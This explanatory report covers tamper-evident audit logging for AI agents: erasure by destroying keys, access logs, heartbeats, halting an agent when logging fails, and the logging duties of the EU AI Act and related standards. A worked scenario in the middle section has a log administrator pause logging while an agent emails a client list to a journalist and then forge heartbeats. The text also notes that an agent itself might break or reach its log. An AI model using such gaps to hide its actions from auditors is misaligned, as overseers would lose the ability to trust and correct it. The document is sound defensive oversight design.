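Without step 4, the auditor would have to call that email undecidable. Even with a copy from the lawyer, the auditor can't use entry 212 to prove what the email contained. The firm could have made that proof possible by recording a plain hash of the email, but then anyone could have tested guesses about the contents.

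Whether a firm can delete a single record by destroying its key depends on how the system derives its keys. In Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each entry's key from a key that covers a whole period. Deleting one entry's key doesn't make the entry unreadable, because anyone with the period key can compute it again. The operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the period key, and other people's entries may depend on it. Separate random keys suit individual deletion requests better, but the firm then has many more keys to manage.

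Kodathala's gateway deletes the encrypted contents instead. It keeps the row, marks it as redacted and logs the redaction, and the chain still verifies. But one master key protects all the contents, so an old backup of the database might still be readable. This method also wouldn't work in compliance mode, where nobody can delete the contents before the lock expires.

### Whether the law accepts a destroyed key

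The law on this isn't settled. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying a key is legally sufficient. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), which deletes contents but keeps their hashes, likewise leaves compliance with Article 17 to legal analysis in each jurisdiction.

The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version in July 2026. The guidelines cover blockchains, but a log that nobody can delete raises much the same problem. When the EDPB announced the draft in 2025, it advised against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes the draft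 as saying that deletion "might be technically impracticable" for data stored directly on a blockchain. In the draft, the EDPB therefore expected designers to provide for people's rights from the start. A firm that chose compliance mode for its own log would probably get less sympathy than a participant in a public blockchain, because the firm could have chosen a different lock.

In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final text for not giving more guidance on when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The firm that keeps the records can argue that nobody can connect entry 212 to Ms Okafor without the key, but it can't be sure that a regulator would agree. The argument fails if a backup of the key survives. It is also weaker if the unencrypted part of the entry identifies her, for example through an approval reference number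 that leads to a record with her name.

Privacy law may also limit the rule that corrections should be new entries. Perez-Taboada explains in a co-written summary of the draft that new transactions should correct old data without altering it, unless the correction requires deletion. According to Slaughter and May, the EDPB acknowledges that some corrections may require erasure. If an entry wrongly described Ms Okafor as a fraud suspect, adding a correction would leave the accusation visible to anyone with read access to the log. The firm could destroy the key to the old entry and keep the correction, as long as the correction doesn't repeat the accusation.

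## Recording what is done to the logs themselves

The firm's permissions limit what each person may do to the agent's log, but they don't show what anyone did. Suppose a newspaper prints a client's details in May, and those details are in the March log. The hash chain would pass verification however many engineers had read the entry, and it would also pass if someone had turned logging off for an hour.

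An access log records what people and programs do to another log. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (SP 800-92, 2006) advises organisations to decide who may see log data and how to log that access. Its draft replacement, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), covers planning but not implementation, so the 2006 guide is still more useful here.

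### What to record

| Event | Details to record | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Who searched, for what, and which entries they saw | Who could have leaked a client's details |
| Export | The query, and a fingerprint of the resulting file | Whether someone left out dates, accounts or fields before handing over the file |
| Failed write | The writer, the time and the reason | Whether a quiet hour was really quiet, and whether the agent's account tried to reach the log |
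| Pause or restart | Who did it and when | How long the gap lasted and who caused it |
| Change of permissions | The old and new permissions, and who changed them | Whether someone gave themselves delete permission for a few minutes |
| Change of filter | The old and new filters | Whether refused emails vanished from the log because the agent stopped attempting them or because someone stopped logging them |
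| Change of retention | The old and new periods, and who approved the change | Whether a missing entry expired on schedule or someone brought the date forward |
| Use of keys | Who created, copied or destroyed a key | Which signatures to doubt, and whether an unreadable entry was an approved erasure |

When operators record what is done to a log, they are most likely to leave out reads. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google always logs changes to a customer's settings but leaves most logs of data access off by default because they can be very large. Recording reads of an agent's log should produce less data, since people probably read the log far less often than the harness writes to it.

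The search terms matter as much as the fact of the search. NIST's optional enhancement AU-12(4) covers recording the terms that people use to query personal data. If an engineer searched the log for "journalist" the day before reporting a logging bug, an auditor would want to know. But search terms can contain clients' names, so the access log also needs limits on who can read it.

There can be legitimate reasons to change a log filter. Under the main AU-12 control, which covers the creation of audit records, the organisation chooses who may decide which events each component logs. The enhancement AU-12(3) lets chosen staff quickly change what is logged, for example to log more during an attack or less when resources are short. NIST's older guide also allows administrators, as a last resort, to cut logging temporarily when an attack produces the same entry over and over. It says they should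 tell whoever runs the central log. AU-12 doesn't specifically require a record of each change, so the organisation has to add these changes to its own list of events to log.

Successful writes are better left out of the access log, because the agent's log already contains them. Also, if the access log were kept in the same store and recorded every write to it, each entry would cause another entry.

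### Who should write it

The system that grants or refuses each request is best placed to record what is done to the log, because nobody can read or change the log without going through it. For the firm, that system is the cloud platform on which the log service runs. The log administrator's notes wouldn't be reliable, since an administrator who paused the log improperly could leave that out.

The access log should then go to an account that the log administrator can't enter. If one login controls both logs, a person can pause the access log and then the agent's log. AWS warns that users with full permissions for CloudTrail, its service for recording activity in a customer's account, can disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions. It recommends a separate account for log storage, open only to a few trusted administrators. Separate accounts don't help much if the same person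 can reset the passwords to both.

At the firm, an internal audit team with no role in running the agent or its log would be a better keeper of this record than the security officer, who edits the permissions and shouldn't keep the only record of those edits. NIST's guide similarly notes that on ordinary systems, a reviewer other than the system's administrator can confirm that logging is on.

The platform records only requests that reach it. If an engineer turns off logging inside the harness, no request reaches the platform, and the only sign is that entries stop arriving.

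### Who watches the second log

Another log adds protection only if its keeper is independent of the people whose actions it records, so adding logs under the same administrator doesn't help. Internal audit could tamper with the access log, for example, and a third log to record that tampering would need a keeper outside internal audit. A fourth log, recording changes to the third, would likewise need a keeper independent of the third log's keeper.

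The sequence of logs can stop at one kept by a party with no power over the first log. Internal audit can't pause, edit or delete the agent's log, so it has no tampering of its own there to hide. It could delete the record of the log administrator's pause, but only to help the administrator. Hiding the pause therefore takes two people on different teams, which is probably enough protection for a dispute about one employee's conduct.

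A client who distrusts the whole firm needs one more level of oversight, because a manager could give orders to both teams. An outside witness can provide it by holding checkpoints of both logs. The witness can't pause or change either log, so a third log recording the witness's actions would add little.

The cloud provider could also keep the final record of what is done to the logs. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a record of the last 90 days of management events, such as changes to settings, that customers can't alter. Customers can also set up a trail, which delivers a longer and more detailed record to their own storage, but changing the trail doesn't affect the event history. However, if AWS also stores the first log, it has some power over that log too. Google offers records of its staff's access to customers' content, but Google produces these records itself.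 A provider has little reason to help a firm deceive its client, but it is a weaker choice if it also supplies the agent's model, because it might then share the blame.

Even with an outside witness, the client has to trust that the platform reported each request accurately and that the witness didn't collude with the firm. Somebody also has to read the access log before a client complains, because a log read only afterwards can help explain a pause but can't help end it. NIST's guide says many administrators find log analysis boring and suggests rotating the work to prevent burnout.

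### Noticing that entries have stopped

Numbering the entries can reveal a missing one, but the firm's log service numbers them as they arrive, so an entry that never arrives leaves no gap. The harness should therefore add its own number to each entry before sending it. Even then, the numbers can't reveal events the harness never tried to log, or entries missing from the end.

A heartbeat is an entry that a program sends at regular intervals even when nothing has happened, so a missing entry means a fault or a pause. CloudTrail's hourly digests work similarly. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes a digest as a file that lists the log files delivered in that hour with their hashes, and includes the previous digest's signature. CloudTrail sends a digest even if it delivered no log files that hour. When someone stops logging, it sends a final digest, which can cover the stop command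 itself. The first digest after logging restarts has blank fields where the previous digest's details would go. An auditor can use these two digests to find where the gap starts and ends.

A gap in the digests can also have a harmless cause, such as incorrect storage permissions or a CloudTrail outage. CloudTrail later tries to deliver the missing digests, possibly out of order, and the chain can look broken in the meantime. An auditor should check again later and look for a stop command before suspecting anyone.

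The results of these checks are easy to misread. In an example from AWS, the checking tool reports that 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid. The second figure leaves out the files listed in the invalid digest, because the tool can't check them. Someone who read only that figure would not realize that an hour of logs can't be verified.

Heartbeats have to take the same route as ordinary entries. If a separate program sends them straight to the log service, they will keep arriving after the harness has stopped logging. Even heartbeats that take the right route don't reveal a filter that drops only some other kinds of entry. To test for such a filter, the firm could have the agent send a daily email to a mailbox the firm controls, and check that the email appears in both the harness's log and the gateway's.

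NIST's AU-5 control requires an organisation to alert staff when logging fails, but lets it choose which staff to alert and how quickly. csf.tools' *AU-5* shows that all three of NIST's security baselines include this control, but only the High baseline adds real-time alerts. Under the other two, an organisation could apparently set a deadline of a day, and an agent might send hundreds of emails in that time.

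A crashed harness can't report its own crash, so the alert should come from the receiving end. Internal audit could run a small program that checks for a heartbeat every minute and sends an alert after three are missing. The alert shouldn't go only to the log administrator, who may have stopped the heartbeats.

### Ten minutes without a log

Suppose the harness sends a heartbeat at the start of every minute, and the log service gives the client a checkpoint every five minutes. At 14:00:30 the log administrator stops the service from accepting entries, and at 14:10:30 lets it accept them again. At 14:04 the agent emails the client list to a journalist. The harness tries to log the tool call and its result, but the service rejects both entries. The mail gateway sends its entries to the same service, so its log stops too. The firm's second writer doesn't help here, because one person could pause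 both logs.

The harness's log should now be missing ten heartbeats, from 14:01 to 14:10. If the administrator also controls the log's keys, they can add ten false heartbeats that evening and rebuild the chain. The table shows what an auditor could then learn from the harness's log under each kind of protection.

| Question | Single log | With a separately administered access log | With outside checkpoints |
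|---|---|---|---|
| Did logging stop? | No sign of it | Yes, from 14:00:30 to 14:10:30 | Yes, at some point between 14:00 and 14:15 |
| Who stopped it? | Unknown | The log administrator's account | Unknown |
| Did the log miss anything except heartbeats? | Unknown | Yes, two entries at 14:04 | Unknown |
| What did the missing entries contain? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The access log shows 12 rejected writes from the harness, ten of which were heartbeats. Suppose the log itself had 480 entries at 14:00. The client's checkpoints for 14:05 and 14:10 also give 480, although heartbeats alone should have brought the count to 485 and then 490. Without heartbeats, a constant count would look like ten minutes of inactivity. The false heartbeats make the log internally consistent, but it still doesn't match the client's checkpoints.

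The firm benefits from having both, because the access log identifies an account and the checkpoints don't depend on anyone at the firm, but neither can recover the email. NIST's guide recommends keeping important entries both on the machine that produced them and on a central server, partly so that investigators can compare the copies and see what someone removed. If the gateway kept its own copy, that copy would still include the delivery to the journalist.

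Similarly, if an administrator stopped a CloudTrail trail for ten minutes, the event history should contain the stop, the restart and any changes to settings in between. It would not show whether the administrator read confidential files during that time, because AWS classes reads of stored files as data events, which the event history leaves out. After 90 days, the event history would no longer include the stop either.

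### Whether to stop the agent when logging fails

In the example, the harness let the email go out even though the log service was rejecting entries. The firm could have set the harness to stop the agent instead.

The case for stopping the agent when logging fails is that nobody can audit an action that left no record. If the agent continues, anyone who can break the log, which may include the agent itself, can also hide actions from the auditors. Most office work can wait ten minutes, so a stop often does little harm.

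However, most logging failures are probably accidents, and a firm that stops work for each one makes its log service a single point of failure, which an attacker could exploit. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a client's files may leave some of them in neither place, and one that monitors a safety alarm shouldn't stop because a disk is full.

Under NIST's enhancement AU-5(4), an organisation can have a system shut down fully, shut down partly or run in a reduced mode when logging fails, unless a backup log is available. AU-5(5) covers the backup, which may record only some of what the main log does. None of NIST's baselines includes either enhancement. NIST's older guide is firmer about full logs. It says that stopping logging while the system carries on is generally unacceptable, but that overwriting the oldest entries is often acceptable for less important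 logs. Where logging is critical, it says the program that produces the entries may have to shut down.

The decision doesn't have to be the same for every action. The firm could use rules like these:

| What the agent is doing | If the log service stops accepting entries |
|---|---|
| Reading files or drafting a summary | Continue for up to an hour, with entries in a local backup log |
| Emailing someone outside the firm | Hold the email until the service accepts an entry |
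| Making a change with several steps | Finish or undo the current step, then stop |
| Handling something where delay could injure someone | Continue with the backup log and alert a person immediately |

Holding the document agent's external emails seems clearly right, because nobody can recall an email to a journalist and a short delay rarely matters. The backup log has a time limit because it sits on the harness's machine, where an intruder or the agent may be able to reach it.

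These rules work only if the harness detects the failure before it acts. It should log the intended email, wait for the logging service to confirm that the entry is stored, and only then send the email. If the log fails after that, the auditor at least knows that an email may have gone out. When NIST wrote its guide, however, most versions of syslog, a common system for sending log entries between machines, used a protocol that doesn't confirm delivery. A harness using that protocol would keep sending emails because it couldn't detect that its log entries were being lost.

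Someone will eventually want to override the stop, for example when the log service is down for a day and clients are waiting. The engineers who keep the agent running shouldn't be able to approve the override alone. It should appear in the access log and expire automatically, because an override that somebody forgets to remove lets the agent act without a record, as the administrator's pause did.

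## What laws and standards require of evidence writers

So far, the law does little to make an agent's records trustworthy to outsiders. The EU's AI Act will require some systems to keep a log, but its logging articles don't require anyone to protect the log against tampering or to keep a second log. Some of the voluntary and unfinished guidance goes further on protecting logs.

| Instrument | Status | What it requires or recommends |
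|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding, but only for high-risk systems and from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | An automatic log, kept for at least six months |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard on AI logging | Unfinished in September 2026; voluntary | Ways to meet the Act's logging duties |
| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging | Unfinished in September 2026; voluntary | Common requirements for recording events |
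| AI Identity Management System, an IETF draft | Unfinished; voluntary | Tamper-evident records with seven minimum fields |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published; voluntary | Logs that include details such as an email's recipient |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Published; voluntary | Tamper-evident records that let authorised people reconstruct what an agent did |

### The AI Act's logging duties

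The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The firm's document agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably is. Under the Act, the firm would be the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, which may not be the company that serves the model.

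The main rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent therefore has to work out which events to record.

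Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the same rule for deployers. Both must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

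The duty to keep a log therefore falls on whoever controls it, often the party that an audit would investigate. A deployer could apparently comply with Article 26(6) by keeping its logs in an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit. The Act's general cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, may lead some providers to protect their logs better, but the logging articles do not require this.

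Six months may also be too short. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the log may be gone, and the deployer may not have broken any rule. The applicant could argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a recruitment system should be long enough to cover such complaints, but the Act doesn't specify any period longer than the six-month minimum.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily. Zhao points out that a log of people clicking "confirm" is not evidence that they can do either.

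### Later dates and exemptions

The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. According to its preamble, the delay was needed partly because standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

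Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same agent without Article 12 logging. Agents change often, so many exemptions may be short. But it is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, even though Dai and colleagues found that it can affect how much evidence a harness loses. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

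The rules for products may also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because other EU product law gives equal or better protection. It could limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26. Machinery will get separate rules, which must reflect the Act's requirements on logging and log retention.

The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office some power over companies that might withhold evidence. This power mainly covers AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order these companies to preserve data and documents, give it access to their systems and explain how those systems work. It can also appoint independent outside auditors, which would count in an audit's favour on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.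 Companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face fines.

These powers could make an honest but reluctant company cooperate. They are weaker against a dishonest one, because a fine for an incomplete answer deters only if the AI Office can discover that something is missing. They also don't cover most deployers outside the provider's group, which national authorities still supervise.

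### Two readings of Article 12

Article 12's flexible wording makes sense because the Act covers systems as different as recruitment agents and medical devices. A single list of events would be too long for some and too short for others. Legislators wrote a list for remote biometric identification, which suggests that they left one out elsewhere on purpose. On this reading, a provider complies if its log lets people monitor the particular system well enough.

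*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an undated community post on a forum that the Commission hosts, takes the opposite view. It argues that outsiders tend to request a log after they have stopped trusting the operator, for example in a dispute eighteen months after the event. However detailed the log is, they can't check it and have to trust the company that wrote it. The post concludes that the Act really requires records that a stranger can verify.

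As an interpretation of the law, this goes too far. Two of Article 12's three stated purposes concern monitoring by the provider and the deployer, who can both use a log that no outsider can check. Deployers must cooperate with authorities under Article 26, so the legislators expected some outside scrutiny, but nothing in Article 12 requires the log to be verifiable without the operator's help. The argument is much better as a criticism of the law, because a log that outsiders can't check is of little use to an applicant or regulator who suspects the operator of changing it.

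The post's own solution would also solve only part of the problem. The agent's software would sign a numbered receipt for each action in a published format, and a final marker would show where the sequence ends. Anyone could then check the receipts with a program that shares no code with the software that made them. The post's author promotes a free tool of this kind. But as with any numbered log, the numbers can't reveal an action for which the software never issued a receipt. The log would be better protected, but the agent's own software would still write it.

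### The two logging standards

Which of these readings prevails in practice may depend on prEN 18229-1. It is meant to become a harmonised standard, and authorities would then presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies could still comply in another way, but most would probably prefer the presumption.

According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, a short summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers how to implement logging, which events deployers should monitor, and what the instructions for use should include. Under the draft, providers use risk management to identify which events are worth recording, which is closer to the flexible reading. The draft also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as in its users. The summary doesn't mention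 tamper protection or an independent writer, but it could easily have left out a requirement for either.

The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for details. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes this international standard as common capabilities and requirements, with a supporting information model, for logging events in AI systems. The standard is designed for use with a risk management system. It should at least make logs from different products easier to compare.

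Neither standard was ready when the Commission and companies needed it. Voting on an earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and that the European standard was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. In late September, Zhao found the international standard still at that stage and the European one listed as "Under Approval".

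An operator choosing a logging system before these texts are final has to guess what they will require. Outside checkpoints and a second writer seem fairly safe choices, because a later standard is unlikely to forbid them if the extra records hold no more personal data than the operator needs.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26. It could use them to explain what makes a log adequate for an agent, which would not require amending the Act.

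### Tamper-evident records that omit the recipient

The IETF's AI Identity Management System draft is more explicit about protection. It developed from the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues on confirmations and grants, and an IETF working group has adopted it. Zhao quotes the September 2026 version as requiring that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". In IETF documents, a capitalised MUST is a condition of following the specification and creates no legal duty. The draft may still change. Its requirement is weaker than NIST's AU-9 control, which covers preventing unauthorised deletion as well as detecting it.

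The draft is meant to let people reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. It sets a minimum of seven fields for each audit record, including the action requested. But those fields leave out the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient, so an auditor couldn't use a log with only those fields to check any rule about recipients.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks published in December 2025, helps fill this gap. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. In entry ASI02, on tool misuse, OWASP asks operators to log these details. Operators can and should follow both documents.

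The IETF draft leaves each operator to write its own policy and compliance criteria. It recommends no particular rule, such as requiring a person to approve every external email. This is reasonable for a technical standard, but a firm could truthfully advertise that it follows the draft while its agent sends emails nobody approved.

### Whether regulators agree on a protected log

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. It recommends that developers log tool calls as well as how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information affected its decisions. It also recommends giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.

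An auditor could learn much more from such a log about why an agent sent an email, but a leak would also be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice that operators secure logs separately, because the logs may hold sensitive inputs and so become targets.

They also write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The official texts they quote don't support all of this. Article 12 requires automatic logs. The OECD's principles call for records that allow people to analyse an AI system's results, and two Chinese documents call for operators to keep operational logs or a complete way of auditing them. None of the quoted passages requires tamper-evidence, and the examples of it come mostly from companies, including IBM and Alibaba Cloud.

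There seems to be broad agreement that agents should have logs, but less agreement among regulators that someone must protect those logs. The Singapore Consensus can't settle whether protection should be required, because it describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It makes developers and deployers responsible for logs and doesn't call for anyone else to write them.

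### A named second writer

Under Zhao's proposal for official guidance, the firm would name a second writer for each class of consequential action. Its list might look like this:

| Class of action | Second writer |
|---|---|
| Sending an external email | Mail gateway |
| Approving an external email | Authorisation server |
| Paying an invoice | The firm's bank |
| Deleting a local file | Operating-system monitor |
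| Reading a local file | None |

This would fit well with the flexible reading of Article 12. The guidance wouldn't have to set the same list of events for every system, and the writers named for a medical device could be quite different from those named for a recruitment agent. An operator with no second writer for some action would have to say so, and clients and regulators could then decide whether that was acceptable.

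The proposal has some weak points. Someone has to decide which actions are consequential, and an operator might leave out the awkward ones. A named writer may also be controlled by the same managers as the harness, so the guidance should also require operators to name who controls each writer. A second record creates a second store of personal data, which Zhao would limit to the fields needed to check the claim, with restrictions on access and retention.

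Zhao suggests two further changes. One is for guidance to tie each approval to the exact details it covers, as the firm's policy P-7 does. The other concerns NIST's draft documentation templates, which cover datasets and models but leave whole AI systems for later. The templates give operators no set place to record which version of their approval rules was in force, and an auditor may need to know that to interpret the log.

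Zhao advises buyers to ask a vendor who writes each record, and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. A client could put the answers in a contract, which would bind that vendor to having a second writer even though no law requires one. But a contract mainly protects the companies that sign it, and the people whose details an agent handles usually don't sign it.
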